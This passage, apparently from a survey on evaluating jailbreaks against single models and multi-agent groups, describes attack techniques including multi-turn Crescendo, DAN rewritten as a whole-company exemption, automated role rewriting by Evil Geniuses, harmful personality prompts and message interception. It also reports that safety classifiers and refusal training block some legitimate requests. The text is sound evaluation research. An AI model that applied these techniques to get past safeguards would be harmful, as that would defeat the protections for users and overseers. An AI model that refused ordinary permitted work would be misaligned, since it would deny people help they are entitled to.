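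The wording of a harmful request affects how often it succeeds, even without a template. Shukla and colleagues compared simple harmful requests with ones phrased in technical language, which makes the intent harder to recognise. Without any jailbreak, the technical requests succeeded 11% more often on average. A direct-request baseline therefore depends on how technical the requests sound, and a comparison between one model and a group should use the same wording for both.

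### Attacks spread over several messages

A multi-turn attack can spread its harmful purpose across several messages, which can make it hard to detect because each message may look acceptable on its own. Crescendo, for example, starts with innocent questions and becomes more specific. But multi-turn attacks are not always stronger than single-message ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, Crescendo did less than half as well as the single-message AutoDAN-Turbo, and on gpt-oss-20b the success rate of a multi-turn method called MUSE-A never exceeded 8.5%.

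He and colleagues examined which parts of these conversations matter. They took successful conversations, removed one earlier exchange (a message and its reply), and had the target model answer the same final question again. If r is the judge's harmfulness score for the final answer, between 0 and 1, the contribution of exchange t is

c(t) = r(full conversation) − r(conversation without exchange t).

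If the final answer scores 0.9 with an exchange and 0.2 without it, that exchange contributes 0.7. Removing the exchange made the unsafe final answer safe in 47.1% of cases. The attack still succeeded in the other 52.9%, so roughly half of the exchanges in a successful attack seem to have been unnecessary. Some of the changes could be due to chance, because the model generated a new answer each time.

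The result supports the earlier suggestion that a conversation's content matters more than its length. Experimenters could also apply the method to multi-agent debate by deleting one agent's message from the shared history and rerunning the evaluator, which would show whether that message had contributed to the harmful answer.

The target model also affected whether an attack could succeed after an early refusal. When Qwen2.5-7B refused one of the first two messages, the attack could still succeed later, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded after an early refusal. The timing of refusals is worth recording because two models with the same overall refusal rate can respond very differently to a persistent attacker.

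He and colleagues then trained a small attacker model by reinforcement learning. Earlier methods of this kind gave every message in a successful conversation the same reward, even the unnecessary ones. The new method rewards each message according to its estimated contribution. Across open and closed target models, it raised the success rate by about 25% in relative terms (from 40% to 50%, for example) over the strongest earlier method trained by reinforcement learning. The team also used these estimates to train target models to step in earlier, and found a better balance between safety and usefulness.

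### Frontier models

Much of the evidence on the largest commercial models comes from system cards, in which companies report their own safety tests. These cards suggest that plain harmful requests are now a poor test of leading models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless replies to 98.76% of such requests. In 2026, the company described Claude Opus 5 as maintaining high rates of harmless replies while refusing fewer innocent requests than most recent models.

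Models still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the remaining replies may have been harmless, since a model can respond without giving useful help.

The comparison between the two models may also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score badly. If the cybersecurity figures in *Path to Astra* come from similar prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same disadvantage. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from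 an attacker model whose output it had kept out of the training data.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that read its replies and adjusted their approach over several turns. When an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 8.5%, the attacker would have a 1 − 0.915⁵, or about 36%, chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the 8.5% rate comes from deliberately difficult prompts, but the example shows why any success rate has to be reported with the number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in this test too.

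Anthropic and OpenAI measure robustness differently, so their percentages cannot be used to rank one company's models against the other's. VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that Anthropic relied on attack success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks.

#### Training a model to reason about policy

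OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to OpenAI, this lets a model follow specific policies and resist attempts to bypass them. Reasoning first may help against templates that dictate the opening words of a reply, because the model has a chance to consider the policy before it writes those words.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.1 are consistent with a small benefit from reasoning. The model gave harmless replies to 99.06% of plain harmful requests with extended thinking and 98.45% without it, but the margins of error overlap. These tests contained no jailbreaks, so they do not show how much reasoning protects against jailbreak templates.

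OpenAI also trains its models on attacks, including those from GPT-Red, one of its automated attackers, to make them more resistant to malicious instructions. In tests where users tried to override instructions from the system or the developer, which have higher priority, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. A DAN-style character claims the same kind of authority when it declares itself exempt from the rules, although the tests covered prompt injection rather than DAN. Training on one kind of situation may not protect a model in another. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that refusals learned in conversation transfer poorly to agents that operate phones.

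#### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate system that labels text or activity as acceptable or not. An input classifier examines the request, and an output classifier examines the answer. A commercial service can combine them with the model's own refusals, so an attacker has to get past several checks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse, and it also looks for misuse afterwards. It used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improved its safeguards against them, which makes any fixed template less likely to work.

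The jailbreak results for Astra exclude these production classifiers, so they are a useful baseline for the model alone, but the actual service has more protection. If an experimenter tested one agent through a commercial service and another on an unprotected copy of a model, the comparison would reflect the classifiers as much as the agents.

Classifiers can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but more safeguards. The two models performed about equally well when the classifiers did not trigger, but Fable 5 scored about as well as the older Opus 4.8 when they did. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It said the classifiers would still block some harmless uses.

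Better refusal training can have a similar drawback. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Which templates have faded

GCG's strings and ICA's examples no longer work well even on Llama-3.1-8B. The 2023 wording of DAN and its variants had lost most of its effect on GPT-3.5 by November of that year. DeepInception has lasted longer on small open models, but a self-reminder stops most of its attacks. A published template is now a weak test of a frontier model, because the developer has had years to train against it and may also filter it.

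Giving a request a new setting has lasted better as a technique than any particular wording. AutoDAN, which starts from old templates and rewrites them, was the most successful of the nine attacks on Llama. CodeChameleon replaces the story with a programming task, and Shukla and colleagues' technical requests resemble professional questions. ActorAttack builds up the setting over a conversation, which helps explain why it still worked on gpt-oss-20b when the single-message methods had nearly stopped working.

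The old templates therefore remain a useful baseline on models that still fall for them. DeepInception's success rate against an undefended group built on Llama-3.1-8B has to differ clearly from the 42% baseline before we can learn anything about the group from it. On a more resistant model, the single-message score may be close to zero while a multi-turn attack succeeds on a third of requests. Since a debate also has several messages, its single-model baseline should include a conversation of similar length.

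## Scoring an attack and comparing one model with a group

Even with the right baseline, a comparison between one model and a group is invalid if researchers score the two differently or give one more chances to fail.

### Four ways to score a reply

The cheapest method is to search the reply for refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes one version. A reply counts as a success if it is not a block or error message from the provider, contains none of 30 refusal phrases, and is at least 10 characters long. The method is free and always gives the same result for a given reply, so the team could use it on about 215,000 replies. But it counts a reply that politely changes the subject as a success and one that apologises before helping as a failure.

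A trained classifier gives the content of a reply a yes-or-no label. HarmBench, for example, uses a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify whether a reply is an instance of a named harmful behaviour.

To turn a judge model's harmfulness grades into a success rate, researchers must choose the lowest grade that counts as a success. Some report the average grade instead, as Li and colleagues did for DeepInception. On that measure, even a complete refusal seems to score 20%.

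A rubric splits the verdict into separate questions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) have a judge model decide whether the reply refuses, then grade how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two grades are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A reply with a 4 for specific and a 3 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

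A convincing reply can still be wrong. Under the stricter standard in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), a successful reply must be relevant, factually correct and complete enough to use, with its steps in the right order where order matters. This standard can miss wrong replies that the model should still have refused. It also suits some harms better than others. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that harassment can cause harm as soon as the model writes it, whereas help with a harmful activity may need to be correct to cause harm.

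Suppose a researcher sends ten harmful requests inside a template and gets the ten replies in this invented example.

| Reply | Number | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Grade (1 to 5) | Rubric score | Correct and complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses in standard words | 2 | Failure | Failure | 1 | 0 | Failure |
| Declines in unusual words | 1 | Success | Failure | 1 | 0 | Failure |
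| Writes a harmless story on the topic | 2 | Success | Failure | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| Gives general information | 2 | Success | Failure | 2 | 0.25 | Failure |
| Gives detailed but wrong instructions | 1 | Success | Success | 5 | 1 | Failure |
| Apologises, then helps fully | 1 | Failure | Success | 4 | 1 | Success |
| Helps fully | 1 | Success | Success | 5 | 1 | Success |
| **Result** | **10** | **70%** | **30%** | **2.7 on average** | **0.35 on average** | **20%** |

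The grades alone can produce three different percentages. Dividing the average by 5 gives 54%, counting every grade of 3 or more as a success gives 50%, and counting only 5s gives 20%. If the researcher searched a group's replies for refusal phrases but checked a single model's replies for correctness, the group would appear 50 percentage points more vulnerable even if both had given the same replies.

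### How often a compliant reply is useless

Souly and colleagues compared nine scoring methods with human judgement. Five paid labellers graded 1,361 replies to 60 requests, from four models under 17 jailbreaks. The team treated the median grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the correct score. The table shows how far above that score five of the methods were on average, and how well each reproduced the human ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

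| Method | Average overestimate | Agreement on ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 grade from 1 to 5 | 0.208 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overestimated success by nearly half the scoring scale and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. The rubric did far better, but the test came from its developers. The reported errors also imply that people scored about three quarters of the replies zero, so a method could do well largely by recognising worthless replies.

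One reason for the overestimates is that some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. To measure ability separately from willingness to answer, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions, so neither model had much reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers.

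Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, either through a system prompt or through further training, and then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers back. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded sums to mention things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They define the *jailbreak tax* as

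tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

and count only questions that the jailbroken model answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR's tax of about 91% would leave it solving only about 8% of those it answered. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%, depending on the attack. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax, and larger models did not pay a lower one.

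The attacks caused the loss, not the added refusals, since a simple system-prompt override restored the answers without reducing accuracy. PAIR's high tax is surprising because PAIR was among the most effective attacks on the StrongREJECT scale. Both findings could hold if PAIR's replies were specific and convincing but wrong, or if its rewriting harms a sum, where every detail matters, more than an open question. Neither DAN nor DeepInception was among the eight attacks, so their tax is unknown. The tax may also be smaller on newer models, as the title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) suggests.

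*JailMeter* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many compliant replies to harmful requests are useless. It collects 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini did not refuse, from eight attacks including DeepInception. Human labelers marked only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks, so counting every non-refusal as a success would have more than quadrupled the number of successes. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes typical failures, such as replies that are unrelated to the request or consist of superficial fragments.

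### When the judge is wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran six scoring methods on those 330 replies, using the same judge model for the five methods that need one. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each separately. It agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of the replies, compared with 93.0% for StrongREJECT and 85.5% for JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict from the judge. However, labeling every reply a failure would have matched 78% of the human labels.

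The published figures for JailbreakBench imply that it flagged 85 replies, of which 55 were real successes, and missed another 18. Its attack success rate of 26% is close to the 22% found by human raters because the 30 wrongly flagged replies partly offset the 18 missed ones. These errors may not cancel in the same way for a group of agents, whose replies can look quite different from a single model's.

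*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much larger errors. The team ran several attacks on four open models, kept the replies that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labellers judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, even though they counted any reply that complied at least partly, whether or not it was correct. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts are clear.)

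A judge can do well on an ordinary test and still produce mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful replies and 396 harmless ones, so only 19% of the flagged replies are harmful. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed.

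Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a selection of replies, half of them harmful and half harmless. The selection contained few easy cases because StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in it, so the result does not mean that judges do this badly on all replies. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

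If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rates differ because the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

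Agents in a debate write in character and respond to one another, so a judge may well make different errors on their messages than on ordinary chat replies. Researchers should therefore have people check a random sample from each condition, including replies that the judge did not flag. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), estimates based on random human checks stayed valid even when the judges were biased or shared the same errors, and better judges only reduced the number of human labels needed.

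### What a comparison must hold fixed

The model version, the requests and the judge should be the same for the single model and the group. The requests also need to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten questions about political activities that an earlier study had treated as prohibited, and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Duplicate requests also skew the score. According to Souly and colleagues, 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that refuses this one topic gets credit many times.

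The attacker's access and number of attempts need to be the same for the single model and the group too. If the attacker may adapt a template to the agents' roles, a fair comparison also allows adapting it to the single model. And if a harmful message from any agent counts as a successful attack on the group, the attacker must be able to read every message.

Differences in role text are easy to overlook when comparing one model with a group. *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (Qi, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with several kinds of debate, using the same models, requests and judge. The single model's system prompt only called it a helpful assistant, while the debaters had roles, including an angel and a devil in one design. One of the study's main measures was the highest harmfulness grade that any agent received in any round, whereas the single model gave only one reply. The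 comparison therefore changed the role text and the number of attempts as well as the presence of other agents.

Qi and colleagues also graded the final answer separately, which removes the advantage of taking the worst of many replies but not the difference in role text.

### Why the number of replies matters

The chance of at least one harmful reply, worked out earlier for three and five agents, follows a general formula. For *n* independent replies that are each harmful with probability *p*, it is

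1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Three debaters who each speak in three rounds produce nine replies. If each reply independently has a *p* = 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The average highest grade also rises with the number of replies. If a reply gets a 5 with probability 10% and otherwise a 1, a single reply averages 1.4, but the highest of nine averages 3.45.

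More replies also mean more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies, it will flag at least one of nine harmless replies 31% of the time. A group that wrote nothing harmful would then have a measured success rate of 31%, compared with 4% for one model that replied once.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating a direct request can work about as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. A large evaluation of Llama 2 7B had reported a success rate of 31% for direct requests, based on one reply per request, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, based on about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each direct request, at least one succeeded for 83% of the requests. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they used a different judge and set the model to choose its words more randomly than usual. Still, most of the best jailbreak's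 apparent advantage may have come from extra attempts.

Replies are not independent when some requests are much easier than others. Suppose *p* is 20% for half the requests and 0 for the rest. The average is still 10%, but nine replies now include a success for only 43% of requests. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, the rate stays at 10% however many replies are sampled. Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore overestimates the effect of repetition whenever requests differ in difficulty.

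Agents that read one another's messages create another kind of dependence. The general formula is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*ₜ is the chance that reply *t* is harmful if all the replies before it were safe. Suppose the first three replies each have a 10% chance of being harmful. If the discussion raises the chance to 20% for each of the other six, the total is 81%. If earlier refusals make later ones more likely and lower the chance to 5%, the total is 46%, less than for independent replies.

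Once one agent has written something harmful, further harmful messages don't change the "at least one" rate. To measure how harm spreads, researchers need to count later harmful replies or check whether the harm reaches the final answer.

### The four-cell design

To separate the effect of a template from the effect of a group, researchers need to test the direct request and the template on both a single model and the group.

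| | One model | Group | Group effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| Template | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| **Template effect** | **38 points** | **55 points** | **Interaction: 17 points** |

The *template effect* is the increase when the template replaces the direct request. The *group effect* is the increase when the group replaces the single model. The *interaction* is the difference between the template's effect on the group and its effect on one model:

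interaction = (65 − 10) − (40 − 2) = 17 points.

An interaction of zero would mean that the template added the same number of points to both.

Because success rates cannot exceed 100%, comparing them in percentage points can hide an interaction or reverse its sign. Suppose a template raises the success rate from 10% to 80% on one model and from 40% to 97% on a group. The increase is smaller on the group in percentage points (57 compared with 70), but larger in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The template multiplies the odds by 48.5 on the group and by 36 on the single model. If a template already succeeds on every request against one model, its success rate against the group cannot be higher. Researchers should therefore report all four rates and include requests that succeed only some of the time.

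The interaction is also harder to estimate than a single rate because it combines the errors of four rates. Souly and colleagues calculate that 313 requests are enough to estimate a jailbreak's average score to within about 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence in the worst case. For an interaction, the margin would be about 9 points if the four errors were independent. Using the same requests in all four cells usually narrows the margin, because a request that is hard in one cell tends to be hard in the others.

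A large interaction can arise even when the agents do not influence one another. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply to 1% of direct requests and to 20% of requests in a template. If nine agents use this model and reply independently, without reading one another's messages, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 9% for a direct request and 87% for a request in a template. The interaction is then (87 − 9) − (20 − 1), or 59 percentage points.

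### Two controls

One control gives a single model each agent's role prompt, with no other agents present. If the devil's prompt alone makes the model more likely to comply, that increase should not be attributed to the debate. The other control samples a single model as many times as the group's agents reply and scores those samples by the same rule as the group, such as taking the highest grade or counting the attack as successful if at least one reply succeeds.

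Researchers can combine the two by running every role prompt as many times as that agent speaks, without passing any messages between agents. This keeps the model, the role text and the number of attempts the same as in the group. In another invented example, the four conditions give these results for one template.

| Condition | Success rate | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, plain system prompt, one reply | 10% | – |
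| One model, role prompts, average per reply | 14% | 4 points |
| One model, role prompts, at least one of nine replies | 60% | 46 points |
| Group, at least one of nine replies | 65% | 5 points |

The group looks 55 percentage points more vulnerable than the single model, but exchanging messages accounts for only 5 of those points. The 60% success rate without messages has to be measured, because the formula for independent replies would predict 74%. A researcher who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that the messages had made the group safer.

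Researchers can test whether the length of the messages matters apart from their content by replacing them with harmless text of the same length. If the study scores only the final answer, the control should give the nine independent replies to the same evaluator, so that one model still writes the answer after reading replies from nine others.

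## Moving chat templates into agents with roles and tools

Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) made the first direct transfer of a chat template to groups of agents in *Evil Geniuses*. They took DAN, which exempts a single character from the rules, and rewrote it to describe a software company whose whole staff is exempt. They wrote this version for the system prompt of ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates such a company, and wrote separate templates for the other groups they attacked. Much of the ChatDev template is DAN with the nouns changed, including rules about tone and reply format that make little sense for a company that writes programs.

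### One model against groups of two, five and seven

Tian and colleagues attacked three published multi-agent frameworks. CAMEL has two agents, one playing a user and the other an assistant. MetaGPT has five and imitates a software firm with written procedures. ChatDev has seven and takes a project through design, coding, testing and documentation. All three ran on GPT-3.5, and ChatDev also ran on GPT-4. For comparison, the team also attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as single models.

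The requests came from AdvBench and from a set of 72 that the team compiled, partly by removing AdvBench's many near-duplicates. The team measured success in three ways. The loosest measure counts any reply that does not explicitly refuse as a success. The next requires some harmful behaviour in the reply, and the strictest requires the harmful behaviour in full detail. The last three columns of the table are for the team's own set.

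| System | Agents | AdvBench, not refused | Not refused | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 95.19% | 88.89% | 41.67% | 15.28% |
| CAMEL, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 96.92% | 94.44% | 34.72% | 29.17% |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 97.31% | 98.61% | 47.22% | 31.94% |
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 100% | 98.61% | 51.38% | 40.28% |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 56.15% | 61.11% | 30.55% | 20.83% |
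| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 7 | 81.92% | 87.50% | 43.06% | 38.89% |

The comparison includes no direct requests, so it fills only the template row of the four-cell design described earlier and cannot show an interaction.

### Fewer refusals or better help

On GPT-3.5, the template had already removed most of the single model's refusals, so ChatDev could not reduce them much further. Fully harmful replies still rose from 11 of the 72 requests with the single model to 29 with ChatDev. Of the replies that were not refusals, 17% were fully harmful for the single model and 41% for ChatDev. If ChatDev's share had stayed at 17%, its few extra non-refusals would have raised the total to only about 12. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from more complete help rather than fewer refusals.

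That is roughly what one would expect from ChatDev, which is designed to turn a one-line request into a finished product. Tian and colleagues write that collaboration improves the quality of responses and also increases their potential for harm. A control with harmless requests, graded for completeness in the same way, would show how much of the increase comes from ChatDev making responses more complete in general.

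GPT-4 differs because it refused more often when used alone. Full harmfulness rose from 15 requests to 28, and by the same calculation, about half of the increase came from fewer refusals. But Tian and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4's discarded responses to a content filter. Some of the apparent drop in refusals may have occurred because the filter missed harmful content in ChatDev's programs and documents, which were an unfamiliar kind of output.

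### The number of agents

Tian and colleagues conclude that harm increases with the number of agents. The GPT-3.5 results in the table fit this conclusion, but the team never varied the number of agents within one framework. CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev also differ in their roles, speaking order, outputs and the wording of the template that the team used on them. The differences in harm are also small, with MetaGPT giving two more fully harmful results than CAMEL, and ChatDev six more than MetaGPT.

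Partial harmfulness doesn't follow the pattern even in this table, since it fell from 41.67% for GPT-3.5 alone to 34.72% for CAMEL. How much this matters depends on whether "partly harmful" includes the fully harmful replies, which the paper doesn't specify. If it does, CAMEL produced fewer harmful replies than the single model (25 compared with 30) but more fully harmful ones. If the two categories are separate, CAMEL produced more harmful replies overall (46 compared with 41).

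The groups also had more chances. Tian and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within five conversational steps for a single agent or ten for a group. Suppose every step is an independent attempt with the same chance of success. Doubling the number of steps would then raise GPT-3.5's full harmfulness from 15.28% to

1 − (1 − 0.1528)² = 28.2%,

which is close to CAMEL's 29.17%. For GPT-4 the result is 37.3%, close to ChatDev's 38.89%. These are generous estimates, because some requests are harder than others and a later step in a conversation is not a fresh attempt. They still show that the longer limit could explain a large part of the difference.

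Later attacks on the same frameworks suggest that how a framework passes on the task matters more than how many agents it has. *Shadows in the Code* (2025) measured how often attacked groups of agents produced software with working malicious behaviour. When the user was malicious and the agents were not, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on ChatDev, 71% on AgentVerse and 45% on MetaGPT. The study suggests that MetaGPT was the most resistant because only its first agent receives the user's task, while the other two frameworks broadcast it to all agents. When the agents were malicious and the user was not, MetaGPT was the most vulnerable, at 84%, compared with 71% for ChatDev and 45% for AgentVerse. Each framework has the same number of agents under both attacks, so that number cannot explain why the order changed.

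Whoever writes the system prompt also has much more power than an ordinary user. Wei and colleagues' evil confidant template, for example, never worked on GPT-4 as a user message but often did as a system prompt. Tian and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to someone who runs a framework on their own computer or has broken into someone else's, and much less to a customer who can only type a request into a finished service.

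### Which role the attacker rewrites

Besides the hand-adapted template, the project includes Evil Geniuses, a group of three attacking agents that rewrites roles automatically. A writer turns an existing role description into a harmful one that keeps the original duties. A reviewer checks that it still suits the framework, and a tester tries it on the target with a sample request. The cycle repeats until the description passes both checks or the agents reach the round limit.

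A *system-level* attack rewrites the description of the whole organisation, while an *agent-level* attack rewrites the personality of individual agents. On ChatDev, the system-level attack produced fully harmful results for 31 of the 72 requests (43.06%) and the agent-level attack for 20 (27.78%). The automated system-level text did only slightly better than the company version of DAN, which produced 29.

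The generated agent-level prompts also worked on GPT-3.5 alone, getting non-refusals on 97.50% of requests, compared with 93.06% for ChatDev. The two rates probably come from different sets of requests, because 97.50% is impossible with 72 requests but matches the AdvBench result elsewhere in the paper. Without the tester, the ChatDev rate dropped to 47.22%. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from trying prompts on a target and revising them, which an attacker can do equally well with a single model.

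The team then attacked ChatDev's roles and phases separately.

| Part of ChatDev attacked | Not refused | Fully harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief product officer | 80.56% | 20.83% |
| Chief executive | 75.00% | 16.67% |
| Chief technology officer | 68.06% | 18.06% |
| Programmer | 6.94% | 1.39% |
| Reviewer | 0% | 0% |
| Designing phase | 90.28% | 34.72% |
| Coding phase | 73.61% | 23.61% |
| Testing phase | 0% | 0% |
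| Documenting phase | 0% | 0% |

Tian and colleagues attribute these results to rank. Senior agents direct junior ones, so a corrupted executive misleads the others, which the team compares to hierarchies in human societies. But ChatDev's agents also act in sequence, and the influential roles act early. By the time a corrupted reviewer acts, unmodified agents have already handled the request, probably by refusing it. The team did not try giving a junior agent the first turn, which would separate the effect of rank from that of order.

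An experiment in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) also suggests that a role's rank doesn't determine how useful it is to an attacker. The attacker intercepted messages between agents instead of changing their roles. This succeeded more than 75% of the time on MetaGPT, but on ChatDev it failed when the attacker intercepted the chief product officer's or the chief executive's messages, even though those two roles had been the most useful to Tian and colleagues. The 2025 paper attributes this to ChatDev's fixed goal and expected output for each phase, which restrict what a message can change.

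### The domino effect

Tian and colleagues attribute much of the groups' vulnerability to a *domino effect*, in which one jailbroken agent sets off the others. They say this happens both when agents gradually adopt their peers' harmful values and when they break a harmful task into smaller ones that look less objectionable.

In a domino effect, an agent that would otherwise have refused complies because of what another agent wrote. The company template cannot demonstrate this, because its exemption already covers every employee. The attack on the chief product officer is better evidence. With only that role rewritten, the group produced fully harmful results for 15 of the 72 requests, so the unmodified agents must at least have failed to stop the attack. It is unclear whether the corrupted agent's messages persuaded them or they would have accepted the same subtasks from anyone. The 0% result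 for the reviewer shows that one corrupted agent does not always corrupt the others.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) includes a control that Tian and colleagues lacked, in which an honest subagent replaces the corrupted one. It tests whether false information from a subagent misleads an orchestrator, which is a different harm from answering a forbidden request. When both agents ran on GPT-5.5, the corrupted subagent caused harm on 6 of 180 items. It caused harm on 4 items when both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and on 1 when both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither Claude result was statistically significant. The effect grew as the subagent became weaker relative to the orchestrator. All the agents in Tian and colleagues' groups ran on the same model, and the newer study found almost no effect in that arrangement.

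Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted a fabrication in a message from a peer, but accepted the same fabrication when it arrived as a subagent's tool result. Whether one agent's failure spreads may therefore depend on how the surrounding program labels that agent's output.

### Harmful personalities

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PsySafe*, attacked multi-agent systems by giving agents harmful personalities. Their prompt describes the bad side of six dimensions of human morality, instructs the agent to follow these traits closely, and includes worked examples that disguise a dangerous task. They put this prompt in the user's message, in an agent's system prompt, or in both.

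The team used two measures. The *process danger rate* is the share of tasks on which any agent does something dangerous, even if the group later corrects it. The *joint danger rate* is the share on which all agents do so in the same round. The table shows the results on dangerous tasks for four frameworks running on GPT-3.5, with the prompt in both places.

| Framework | Process danger, no attack | Process danger, attacked | Joint danger in the first round, attacked |
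| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAMEL | 16.0% | 96.8% | 32.3% |
| AutoGen | 31.2% | 97.7% | 13.6% |
| MetaGPT | 14.7% | 80.8% | 33.4% |
| AutoGPT | 3.6% | 95.3% | 73.6% |

The process danger rate counts a task as dangerous if any reply in it is dangerous. AutoGen's two agents speak in three rounds, producing six replies per task. If each reply were independently dangerous 6% of the time, the rate would be 31%, the same as AutoGen's rate with no attack. Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons include no single-model baseline, so their results cannot show how much grouping the agents added to the danger.

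The underlying model matters a great deal. On a smaller set of 65 dangerous tasks, the team kept AutoGen and the attack the same and changed the model. Process danger was 98.4% with GPT-3.5, 83.0% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 30.8% with GPT-4 Turbo and 0% with Claude 2, even though Claude 2 also received an extra jailbreak prompt. Changing the framework while keeping GPT-3.5 had made a difference of only 17 points.

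On the same 65 tasks, the process danger rate was 40.0% for an ordinary jailbreak from the Jailbreak Chat website and 38.5% for Zhang and colleagues' prompt without the personality text. The personality text seems to account for most of the difference, but its effect went beyond jailbreaking. With it, AutoGen's agents also produced something dangerous on each of 60 harmless tasks, so an attacker who writes such a role has already requested harm, whatever the user asks for later.

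These experiments also count against a simple domino effect, which should make joint danger more common as the conversation continues. On GPT-3.5, joint danger fell from 38.4% in the first round to 27.6% in the second and 21.5% in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dangerous text builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers their safety training. But joint danger rose from 60.0% to 70.8% with Vicuna-13B, and by about one task per round with the older GPT-4. A shared history full of harmful text seems to make some models refuse and others continue.

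### One agent with tools

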